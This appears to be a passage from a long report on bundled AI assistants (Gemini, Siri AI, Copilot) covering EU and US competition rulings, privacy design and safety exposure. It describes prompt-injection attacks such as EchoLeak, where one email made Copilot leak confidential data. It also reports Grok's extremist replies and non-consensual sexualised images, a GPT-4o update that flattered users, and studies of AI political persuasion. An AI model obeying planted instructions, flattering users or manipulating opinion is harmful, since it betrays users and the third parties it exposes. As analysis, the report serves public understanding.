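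On 29 September 2026, Google announced that it had appealed both this decision and a separate one about sharing search data. Its competition director, Oliver Bethell, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that the cases are before the EU's General Court. As with Meta's appeal, the obligations continue unless a court suspends them. In the appeal against this decision, the judges may have to weigh the security of the whole operating system against access for competitors. Google lost a legally unrelated Android case in July, when the EU's highest court confirmed a €4.125 billion fine over older practices.

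### Distribution contracts in the United States

The Commission's decision covers what assistants can do on a phone. It doesn't stop phone makers from preinstalling an assistant, making it the default and charging for the position. In 2024 a US judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying for default positions. The government wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for placement. In his September 2025 remedy, he refused both requests but banned exclusive distribution contracts for Gemini as well as for Search, Chrome and Google Assistant.

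Mehta extended the remedy to Gemini, which was not the subject of the original case, because he did not want Google to carry its dominance in search over to AI. A Google executive testified that the company began paying Samsung in January 2025 to preinstall Gemini on its phones. Under the remedy, Google can still pay for this, but it cannot stop Samsung from also offering another assistant. It also cannot require phone makers to accept Gemini in order to get the Play Store, Android's main app store, or tie revenue-sharing payments to keeping Gemini on a device for more than a year.

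Scott Morton sees Google's reserving of features for Gemini as a repeat of its strategy in search, where it paid tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default. The American remedy restricts Google's contracts and makes it share some search data with qualified competitors, but does not require it to open those features. A phone maker in the United States can put a rival next to Gemini and give it deeper access, but an assistant that people download themselves can do no more on the phone than before. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states appealed the following month, so the higher court could lift or tighten the limits on Gemini's contracts.

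## Siri AI on the iPhone

Google's AI technology also reaches people who chose an iPhone over an Android phone. Apple built the models behind Siri AI with Google's help and released the assistant as a beta with iOS 27 in September 2026. It replaces the old Siri voice assistant and can search much of what people keep on their phones. Apple has withheld it from iPhones in the EU, where the law would require Apple to give rival assistants the same access.

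### What Siri AI reads and does

People open Siri AI by saying "Hey Siri", pressing the side button or swiping down from the top of the screen. It can answer questions about whatever is on the screen and search the user's messages, emails, photos, files and notes. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* lists requests it can handle, such as finding a lease that a landlord emailed or a door code that a friend texted. The phone searches an index of the user's content, and this index stays on the device. It includes other companies' apps only if their developers add them. Access to information such as door codes makes the assistant more useful, but also makes a leak more harmful.

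Siri AI can also act in apps, for example by moving a meeting or sending the day's photos to a friend. It can do this in other companies' apps only where the developers have added support, whereas Gemini can also operate an app through the screen. This restriction makes Siri AI less capable but also limits what an attacker could do by hijacking it. According to Apple (2026), Siri AI drafts messages in the style the user normally uses with the recipient. This saves editing but makes it harder for the recipient to notice a message the user never meant to send.

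Many iPhone owners don't have Siri AI. It requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and it worked only in English until Apple added more languages on 26 October. Apple left China out of the launch while it worked through regulatory requirements there.

### What runs on the phone and what runs on servers

Software called the System Orchestrator chooses a model for each request based on how complex it is and how much personal information it needs. Apple describes five models, two of which run on the device. The smaller has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The larger has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, and it runs only on Apple's more powerful devices.

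The other three run on Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers that do not keep people's data after answering and that even Apple's administrators cannot look inside. Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can check this, and Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved. For the hardest requests, including those that use other tools, Apple extended the system to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple acknowledged in June, in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, that these servers would get the full set of protections only gradually, over the summer's test period.

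These measures address the risk that Apple, Google or an intruder on the servers reads people's data. They do not address prompt injection, because a protected server still processes an instruction planted in an email along with the rest of the message.

The protections also make faults harder to find, as with WhatsApp's Incognito Chat. Apple said in June that it did not train its models on users' interactions. By October, a test version of its Apple TV software contained a setting that would let people share their conversations to improve the models. Such sharing might help Apple find mistakes.

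Apple has published more about the models' quality than about their safety. Human graders preferred its main server model on 64.7% of prompts and the previous year's model on 8.7%. Apple's overview describes language-specific safety filters and tests in which native speakers try to provoke bad answers, but gives no failure rates.

Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) notes that Apple had promised such an assistant two years earlier. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a US lawsuit over the delay. It could tolerate being late because people also buy iPhones for other reasons, but the delay does not mean that it spent the time on safety.

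### How much of Siri AI comes from Google

In January, Google (2026) and Apple jointly announced that the next Apple models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple sounded more independent in June, when Craig Federighi, its head of software, told reporters that "the amount of the Google Assistant we use is none". MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that he meant Apple does not use Google Search or the Gemini models that Google supplies to its customers.

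Google's models still helped to train Apple's. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice-president for AI, said that Apple had trained four of the five on proprietary data and refined them using answers from Google's most advanced Gemini models, a technique called distillation. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) describes all five as distilled from Gemini. The most capable model also depends on Google's data centres.

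The two main mobile systems therefore now rely on related models. A model trained on another's answers can pick up mistakes as well as skills, so a factual error about a medicine or a tendency to flatter users could pass from Gemini to Siri AI. But Apple's own training and filters might remove that fault or introduce a different one, and the two assistants have different permissions. A planted instruction that works on Gemini might not work on Siri AI, so researchers would need to test both.

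Although the two assistants are related, Apple does not use the systems through which Google serves Gemini. Google's improved classifiers protect Gemini's users, but Apple would probably have to make a similar repair itself to protect Siri's users.

### Using another assistant through Siri

Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported in March that Apple planned to let Siri use outside assistants other than ChatGPT, the only one it had offered until then. In June, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) described a planned feature called Extensions, which would let users choose an assistant from any company that supported it. But Mendes, in *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch*, found only ChatGPT in the Siri app when he tried a test version of iOS 27. Apple may have added others since.

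To ask ChatGPT, users held a finger on the text box and selected it. Neither assistant had access to what users had told the other. The app went back to Siri after users closed it, and they could not make ChatGPT the default. People who doubt one of Siri's answers can easily ask ChatGPT for a second opinion, but ChatGPT does not get Siri's index of their messages and photos. App developers can also use Claude or Gemini inside their own apps, but that does not let either model replace Siri.

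Apple has made it harder for Mac owners who don't want an AI assistant to avoid one. macOS 27, the latest version, no longer has a single switch for turning off Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features. In October, MacRumors reported that some Mac owners were using a free tool called RemoveMacAI to disable the features and delete the models. Using it requires typing commands, which will put many people off.

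### Why EU iPhones do not have it

The DMA's duty to open features to rivals applies to the iPhone and iPad as well as to Android. On 8 June 2026, the day it introduced Siri AI, Apple announced that EU iPhones and iPads would not get it. Apple argues in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators would make it give any assistant the power to read and send messages, buy things, open files and act in any app, without enough protection. Apple had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let other assistants safely use Siri AI's capabilities. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and phase in the intermediary over 18 months.

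The next day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching Siri AI. He said Apple had failed to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards and had instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. Apple called this plan a gradual rollout, but the Commission considered it an exemption because Siri AI would have had access that its rivals were still waiting for.

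Apple and the Commission also disagree about how far Apple had developed the intermediary. Apple says it designed a solution. MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026) reports that a Commission official told the Financial Times that Apple had not supplied a concrete proposal or explained how the agent would work beyond the general idea. The official added that the delay could have entrenched Siri AI before others had a chance to compete. Apple could answer the first criticism by publishing the design.

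Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, reports that Regnier compared the Commission to a police officer who cannot exempt a driver from the speed limit. But the DMA is less exact than a speed limit, because it does not specify how well an assistant must protect people's messages. The Commission had issued detailed decisions for Apple on connected devices and on the handling of developers' requests (European Commission, *Apple specification proceedings*), but these did not cover AI assistants.

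The Commission also gave Google more time, until August 2027, to open most of the Android features. Apple's 18 months, counted from September 2026, would have ended in March 2028. There are good reasons to treat the companies differently, since Gemini was already on people's phones and Google's deadlines are binding and tied to a list of features. But these reasons support demanding a firm plan from Apple more than they support refusing any delay.

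### Would opening the iPhone make it less safe?

Apple's main argument is that a platform becomes less secure when its owner has to open it to rivals. People who give a new assistant full access to their phones hand over years of messages, photos and files to its developer, and cannot take them back if the developer copies them. Few people can judge how well a company protects such data. The more companies have this access, the more likely one of them is to be careless or dishonest. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* reports that Greg Joswiak, an Apple executive, warned that an outside assistant could delete people's photos and act in their apps without their knowledge.

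The attacks on Gemini and the flaw in ChatGPT's Mac integration showed that the danger is real. But the DMA does not require Apple to give access without protection. The European Commission says a gatekeeper may protect its system with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified. Apple could, for example, ask the user to approve access to messages and photos separately. The Commission accepted certification on Android, so it would probably accept some kind of test on the iPhone too.

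The Android decision also weakens a claim made in June by Rita Wezembeek, a director in the Commission's digital department. She called the security risks a "non-argument" because the DMA allows protective measures. *Google, Apple need to preserve AI assistant choice, senior EU official says* (Crofts, 2026) also reports her assurance that data would go to "reputable search engines". That assurance covers the search data Google has to share, so it does not help someone deciding whether to let a new assistant read their messages. The law allows Apple to protect users, but someone still has to work out which protections are effective.

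Siri AI also faces the risk of hijacking that Apple describes, since it reads strangers' messages and can act in apps. In its statement, Apple mentions researchers who hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos, but does not discuss whether this could happen to Siri AI. Keeping rivals out would not remove this risk, and would leave users without an equally capable assistant to switch to if someone discovered a serious flaw in Siri AI.

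Opening the iPhone to other assistants would expose some people more than others, depending mostly on which assistants they let in. Someone who used only Siri AI would keep most of their present protection, though a friend's assistant could read the messages they had sent to that friend.

An intermediary is a sensible idea in principle. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026), Apple's proposal would have limited the data that assistants could access. If a user asked for the door code, an intermediary could pass on the one text containing it instead of the whole message archive. It could not always tell whether the request came from the user or a planted instruction, so it would still need to ask the user before sharing anything sensitive.

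The fairest version would make Siri AI use the same intermediary as its rivals. If only rivals had to use it, they might be slower or have less access than Siri AI, and the Commission would have good reason to object. If Siri AI had to use it too, Apple could not use it to weaken rivals without weakening its own assistant, and Siri AI's users would also benefit from the extra checks.

### The Mac and the talks

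Apple does offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU. Pixel Envy argues that this makes Apple's security concerns "ring a little hollow", because the Mac already gives other companies' apps considerable freedom. The likely reason for the difference is that the DMA's access rules cover the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems but not the Mac's, so Apple can launch Siri AI on the Mac without having to share its features.

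Apple's position is consistent, since it objects to giving rivals equal access and has never called Siri AI itself unsafe. But it also sells the Mac, on which outside assistants can do a great deal at the user's own risk. There is a case for being stricter with phones, which people carry everywhere and often use for banking. The ChatGPT flaw supports Apple's warning about outside assistants, but it occurred on a Mac, where Apple tolerates them.

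Apple may also gain politically from the delay. *Siri AI isn't coming to Europe because of a decision by Apple* (Longo, 2026) describes the criticism that Apple complies with EU rules in ways that turn users against the regulator. Officials did receive hundreds of emails accusing them of denying Europeans new technology. But Apple is also giving up a selling point for its most important product, which suggests that it has other concerns besides making a political point.

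In July Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the matter with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, and the Commission called the exchange "constructive". iOS 27 came out two months later without Siri AI for EU iPhones, and neither side appears to have announced an agreement by early December 2026. The Commission has prevented Siri AI from getting a head start on those phones, but rival assistants have gained no new access to them either.

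## Copilot in Windows and Office

Windows, like the Mac, lets people install almost any program, so rival assistants can reach its users without Microsoft's permission. Microsoft can still put its own assistant, Copilot, in front of them first. Despite this advantage, Copilot has attracted far fewer people than ChatGPT.

### Where Copilot appears and what people can remove

Copilot arrived in Windows 11 in September 2023 as a panel that opened from the taskbar. In January 2024 Microsoft announced a Copilot key for new keyboards. The assistant later became an ordinary app, and Microsoft added Copilot buttons to Notepad and other small programs.

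Microsoft also built Copilot into Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Since November 2023 it has sold companies a version that can draw on an employee's emails, meetings and files, at a list price of $30 per person per month. Many business subscribers without that licence get a more limited version, Copilot Chat, at no extra cost. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) drew attention to this free bundling in a submission to Britain's competition regulator. Microsoft also added Copilot to its household plans and raised their price.

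People can uninstall the Copilot app from Windows 11. They can also turn the assistant off in Word or Excel, although Microsoft added that setting to one program at a time. In companies, administrators decide who gets the paid version. In January 2026 Microsoft began testing a policy that lets administrators remove the Copilot app from employees' computers, but only if the employee did not install it and has not opened it in the previous 28 days. Leaving Copilot takes some searching through menus, but WhatsApp users cannot remove Meta AI at all.

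### Paid seats and actual use

Microsoft first disclosed sales of the paid version of Copilot in January 2026. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* that it had sold 15 million seats (licences for one person each), equal to about 3.3% of its 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 subscribers. The number reached 20 million in April and passed 30 million in July, according to Law (2026) in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*. The July figure would be a little over 6% of the 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats that Redmond (2026) reports for October in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*.

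These percentages are a poor test of defaults, because an employer has to decide to buy the paid version, and an employee with a paid seat may not use it. Directions on Microsoft (2026) found that many customers were paying 20 to 40% less than the list price.

Copilot's total audience is a better test, since it includes people who got the assistant free. In October 2025 Microsoft reported 150 million monthly users across all its Copilots, including those for programmers and consumers. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT that month. Someone who opens an assistant once a month counts in Microsoft's figure but may not count in OpenAI's, so the gap in regular use was probably even wider.

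Microsoft also reported 900 million monthly users of AI features across its products. People can use these features while doing other work, without deciding to consult an assistant. Bundling seems to have been much better at spreading AI features than at getting people to adopt Copilot.

The gap with ChatGPT may have narrowed since. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports from the October 2026 earnings call that Copilot's daily users had grown nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. But Microsoft gave no new total, so these growth rates are hard to interpret. If Copilot had overtaken ChatGPT, Microsoft would have had good reason to announce it.

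Habit is one likely reason for the slow start. Many people had used ChatGPT at home before their employer offered them Copilot. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the drug company Amgen had bought Copilot for 20,000 employees, but many of them were using ChatGPT a year after the purchase. They could do so easily because ChatGPT works in a browser tab. An assistant that isn't the default on an Android phone is at a greater disadvantage, because it cannot respond to a wake word or read the screen as Gemini can.

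The American think tank ITIF draws the broader conclusion, in its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), that Microsoft's power in assistants is "clearly not substantial", because Copilot competes with Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and others. The user figures support this, but they do not show that Microsoft lacks power over office software. The anonymous AI provider cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Microsoft 365 has 77% of the market for cloud-based business suites.

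That position gives Microsoft time to keep trying. Its new E7 licence combines Copilot with security products and tools for managing AI agents, and the company has already sold millions of seats. An employer may buy the licence for the security products, and its staff then get Copilot as well. A start-up whose assistant disappointed its first customers would be unlikely to get as many chances.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is considering whether to give Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on the company's business software. The CMA's *Investigation Notice* includes Copilot features in programs such as Word and Outlook. According to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026), the regulator might later examine AI features in office software, but its main concern is the cost of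 running Microsoft's programs on rival cloud services. Microsoft replies that customers choose its products for their value and can use alternatives alongside them. The CMA proposed the designation in October 2026 and must decide by 13 February 2027.

### The cheaper plan in Australia

Microsoft added Copilot to its household plans in Australia on 31 October 2024. The yearly price of the Personal plan rose by 45%, from A$109 to A$159, and the price of the Family plan rose by 29%, from A$139 to A$179. The increases applied when existing subscriptions renewed.

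Subscribers could keep their old plan at the old price, without Copilot, by choosing a version called Classic. But Microsoft's two emails and its blog post about the increase did not mention the Classic plan. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, subscribers saw it only after they selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page.

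The ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, sued Microsoft in October 2025 for allegedly misleading about 2.7 million customers. It had learned of the Classic plan largely from consumers' reports and had also read discussions on Reddit. The regulator alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the plan to keep more people on its more expensive plans. It is asking for penalties and compensation.

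Ten days later Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan by the end of that year. It admitted that it "fell short of our standards", according to the law firm Maddocks (2025). The regulator said this was not a settlement and continued the case.

Microsoft's formal defence was less apologetic. According to Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), the company admits that its emails left out the Classic plan, but denies that it had to mention it. Microsoft argues that software subscribers expect changes. It describes Classic as a temporary plan, with no future AI updates, for customers who were about to leave. It also points to an article and a blog post from January 2025 that mentioned the plan.

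The Classic plan's limits gave Microsoft good reason to describe it as temporary, but only a weak reason to leave it out of its emails. Many subscribers would have read an email about their bill without seeing Microsoft's blog. The customer in the ACCC's example received a second email in April 2025, three months after the blog post, and it still offered no way to avoid the increase except cancelling. Maddocks also expects Microsoft to have difficulty persuading the court. The case was still awaiting judgment as of the firm's account of 20 July 2026.

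Nine days after that account, the CMA was investigating the same practice in Britain, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such cases show another limit of sales figures as evidence of demand, because a household that let its plan renew was paying for Copilot whether or not anyone in it used the assistant.

### Recall

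On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new class of computers called Copilot+ PCs. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and makes the contents searchable, so that users can find a chart or web page they only half remember. The screenshots stay on the computer. Microsoft planned to turn the feature on by default.

Britain's data-protection regulator began asking questions within days. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, then examined an early version and found that Recall stored the text from its screenshots in an unencrypted database, which malicious software on the computer could copy. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a program that extracted the data. An intruder could take a searchable record of months of activity at once, rather than having to watch the computer for months, and that record could include messages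 from people who had never agreed to the recording.

On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off unless users turned it on, that it would encrypt the database, and that people would have to prove their identity to open it. Six days later it withdrew Recall from the computers' launch. That September it described a redesign that processed the pictures in a protected part of the computer's memory and let users remove the feature. Microsoft made Recall generally available in April 2025, eleven months after announcing it.

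The redesign addressed the most serious criticism but did not fix every fault. In December 2024 the technology site Tom's Hardware tested a preview and found that Recall still saved some credit card numbers despite a filter meant to exclude sensitive information.

Some software makers blocked Recall themselves. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began marking its window on Windows 11 as copyright-protected, as streaming services do to stop people recording films. This also blocks ordinary screenshots and can interfere with screen readers for blind people, so Signal lets users turn it off. Signal complained that Microsoft had given developers no better way to exclude their apps. That July the company Brave found a better way for its browser, which was to identify all its windows to Windows as private, because Recall ignores private browsing windows.

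Microsoft changed course although hardly anyone had stopped using Windows, and nobody could have abandoned Recall because it was not yet on sale. The researchers' work best explains what Microsoft changed, because the new encryption and identity checks addressed the problems the researchers had demonstrated. Anyone could repeat their tests, so the findings were difficult to dismiss as a general dislike of being watched.

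Politics may better explain why Microsoft acted so quickly. In April 2024 a US government review board criticised the company's security culture after Chinese hackers broke into officials' email. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified about those failures to a congressional committee on 13 June, the day the company postponed Recall. Launching the feature that week would have been awkward, though no public document shows that the hearing caused the delay.

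Microsoft also had sales to lose, because the criticism came before most people had bought a Copilot+ PC. People could punish Microsoft without leaving Windows by keeping their old computer or buying one without Recall, and companies could refuse to order Copilot+ PCs. This makes Recall weaker evidence that criticism works when customers cannot leave.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot reads an employee's incoming email, including messages from strangers, to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that a single email could make it leak confidential information without the employee clicking on anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

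Microsoft and Aim disclosed EchoLeak in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. They reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against a customer, so it is evidence only of what a prompt injection could do inside a company.

Like Google with Gemini, Microsoft could make the repair on its own servers, so every customer got it without installing anything.

But the same arrangement had left all customers dependent on Microsoft alone for about five months. Their security staff could not repair Copilot, and had no reason to switch it off because they did not know about the flaw. If these customers had used several different assistants, an attacker would probably have had to find a separate way into each. However, some smaller suppliers might have taken longer than Microsoft to fix their assistants, or researchers might never have examined them.

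A central fault can defeat companies' protections without an attacker. In early 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails, including drafts, that companies had labelled confidential, despite rules meant to prevent it. Each company had set its own rules, but this one error made them ineffective. Microsoft again fixed the error centrally, but did not say how many customers it had affected.

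### Agents in Windows

Microsoft now wants AI agents to do more of the work on a PC. In November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, wrote that it was evolving into an "agentic OS", and received many hostile replies. That month Microsoft began testing agents that could open programs and handle files while the user did something else. It gave each agent a separate account with limited permissions, and left the feature off until an administrator enabled it. Microsoft warned in its documentation that instructions planted by an attacker could make an agent leak data or install malicious software.

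In February 2026 Microsoft announced that Windows would ask for permission more consistently before letting a program use someone's files, camera or microphone, and that agents would have to be more open about what they were doing. In March Davuluri promised to remove unnecessary Copilot buttons, starting with programs such as Notepad and Photos. Again, Microsoft had responded to complaints without losing many Windows users. But removing a button from Notepad is a small concession, and it does not reduce what an agent can access once someone has turned it on.

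Microsoft has begun to charge for some agents by how much they do. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2026 that the number of tasks Copilot carried out automatically had nearly doubled since July. He also said he did not want customers to use more AI than was worth paying for. But Microsoft earns more when these agents do more, which gives it a reason to make them easy to start and to limit interruptions.

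Since 1 December 2026, Microsoft has turned on usage-based charges by default for small and midsize businesses with Copilot licences. The standard limit is 4,000 credits per user each month, and the firms that manage these licences can set it to zero. Microsoft's defaults could not make people prefer Copilot to ChatGPT, but they may still affect how much a small company pays if it is too busy to change them.

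## How bundling changes who is exposed to a fault

Microsoft offered Copilot to far more people than adopted it, so a platform's size shows how many people could encounter its assistant rather than how many use it. Some figures in this table count the assistant's users and others count the platform's, so they can't be used to rank the cases.

| Assistant | Reach | Did users choose it? | Children | Private data it can read | What it can do |
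|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Over 3 billion WhatsApp users a month | No, and they cannot remove it | From age 13 | What people send it, including group messages that call on it | Answer questions |
| Meta AI and characters across Meta's apps | About 1 billion Meta AI users a month (May 2025) | No, but users start the chats | From age 13; teenagers lost the characters in January 2026 | What people tell it, some of which it remembers | Hold long personal conversations |
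| Xiaowei in WeChat | 30 million users a day, in a test | No, WeChat supplies it | Probably | Moments, payments and locations; chats when a user taps | Send messages, place orders, prepare payments |
| Gemini on Android | Android runs about 60% of mobile users' phones in Europe | No, where the phone comes with it | Probably | Messages, notifications, app data, the screen | Operate other apps |
| Siri AI on the iPhone | iPhone 15 Pro and later, outside the EU and China | No, it came with iOS 27 | Probably | Messages, emails, photos, files | Act in apps that support it |
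| Copilot in Windows and Office | 150 million users a month across all Copilots (October 2025) | Employers choose the paid version | Probably, on home computers | Work emails, meetings and files, in the paid version | Draft and summarise; handle files if an administrator allows agents |

Meta AI has the widest reach but can do little in WhatsApp beyond answering questions. Gemini and Siri AI can do more damage to each person, because they read messages from strangers and act in other apps. Xiaowei could have both wide reach and the ability to act if Tencent releases it to everyone on WeChat.

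### Scale

A simple formula gives the number of faulty conversations in a given period:

**exposure = users × conversations per user × fault rate**

If a billion people each had five conversations a week, and one conversation in 100,000 went badly wrong, there would be 50,000 bad conversations a week. A company that tested 10,000 conversations before release would probably not have seen one.

Companies rarely publish fault rates for ordinary use, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people talk to ChatGPT about problems where a bad answer could be fatal. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at about 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million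 weekly users. At the same rate, an assistant with a billion weekly users would have 1.5 million people in such conversations each week.

Most people at risk may get a good answer, so an estimate of the faults also needs the share of bad answers. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time. If the other 9% applied to everyone at risk, 135,000 people a week would get a poor answer. The real share is probably lower, because OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong. At 1%, the number would be 15,000. Heavy use matters as well as a large audience, because even at 1%, a person who raised the subject in five separate conversations would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

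Even experts do not always agree on what a bad answer is. The clinicians who rated the model's responses for OpenAI agreed 71 to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's rates come from people who sought out ChatGPT, and they may not hold for people who came across an assistant in WhatsApp. Someone who opens the WhatsApp assistant to get a train company's number is probably less likely to bring up suicide than someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening. But bundling also brings in people who have never used a chatbot and may trust a wrong answer more readily. Dangerous conversations could therefore be less common but do more harm when they happen. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change as its users' behaviour changes.

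Bundling increases the number of people exposed to faults in AI assistants only when it reaches people who would otherwise have used no assistant. Some users would have used ChatGPT or another rival instead, and they are better off if the bundled assistant is safer. The companies' user figures do not separate the two groups.

The formula also leaves out people who never use the assistant. When Meta AI gave Barry Smethurst a private individual's phone number, that person was exposed to the fault too. People are also exposed when a friend's assistant reads their messages.

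### One change reaches everyone

The owner of an assistant that runs on central servers can change it for all its users within hours. For example, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not working as intended, and late that night it changed the model's written instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about another 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days from first release to full withdrawal.

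Bundling did not cause this fault, since ChatGPT is not a bundled product. Any assistant that one company runs for all its users can fail this way. But if Meta had made the same change to Meta AI, it would also have reached people who had never wanted a chatbot.

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is more like the six cases, because it is part of the social network X. Users can ask it a question in a public post, and it replies in public. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions that Grok receives with every request. Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that this stopped within a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted. xAI called the change unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok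 kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved, but promised that employees would no longer be able to change Grok without a review.

Grok went wrong again that July, when it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a code update had brought back old instructions. xAI traced the behaviour to three lines, which described Grok as not afraid to offend "politically correct" people and instructed it to match the tone of a post and reply as a human would. Grok therefore echoed the extremists it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, removed the code and published the new instructions.

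The third episode lasted longer and did not begin with a faulty update. On 31 December 2025 Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. At least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were probably sexualised images of women.

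The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center's count includes pictures generated from text alone as well as altered photographs of real people, so it does not measure how many were made without consent. Many of the victims were not using Grok, and even someone who had left X could be among them.

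X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January. About six days later, two weeks after Musk's post, it stopped Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothes. X could have switched the feature off at any time. In May and July, xAI had treated Grok's behaviour as an error to correct, but in January Grok was doing what users asked. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the images. X had less reason to hurry than when Grok was praising Hitler, though this does not prove that it delayed to keep the traffic.

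Outside authorities moved at different speeds. Reuters (2026) reported that Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia had temporarily banned Grok, and that Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission had both opened investigations by 26 January. Ofcom's investigation was still open in October, when the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November (Puri, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*, 2026).

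Grok's public replies also made its faults easy to notice. Conversations with Meta AI or Siri AI are private, so people who receive a strange answer cannot tell whether everyone else is getting it too.

### Influence on political opinion

Grok's South African replies were too clumsy to persuade many people, but a chatbot told to persuade can do much better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had no such conversation. When the researchers contacted participants from an earlier GPT-4o experiment again after a month, 36 to 42% of the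 effect remained.

The researchers also compared the March 2025 version with one from August 2024. Both versions were the same size and differed only in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the researchers would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. An owner can therefore make an assistant more persuasive through an ordinary update, perhaps without meaning to. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

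Such conversations can change what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, mostly among people who already supported the cause. The technique used made little difference. The researchers suspect that the hard part outside a study is reaching people and keeping them talking.

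A near-monopoly platform can reach almost everybody, but it may not keep them talking about politics. It would be a mistake to multiply 12 points by 3 billion users, because the participants were paid for their attention, whereas most people open WhatsApp to write to somebody they know.

Writing tools can influence users' opinions outside political conversations. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of 1,291 writing sessions and interviews with 19 participants, found that people shown AI text suggestions often began judging them before working out their own ideas, and then built on what the AI had offered. They did not notice the AI's influence, and felt in control because they could edit the result. Copilot in Word, Siri AI and Xiaowei all draft text for people who are busy with something else.

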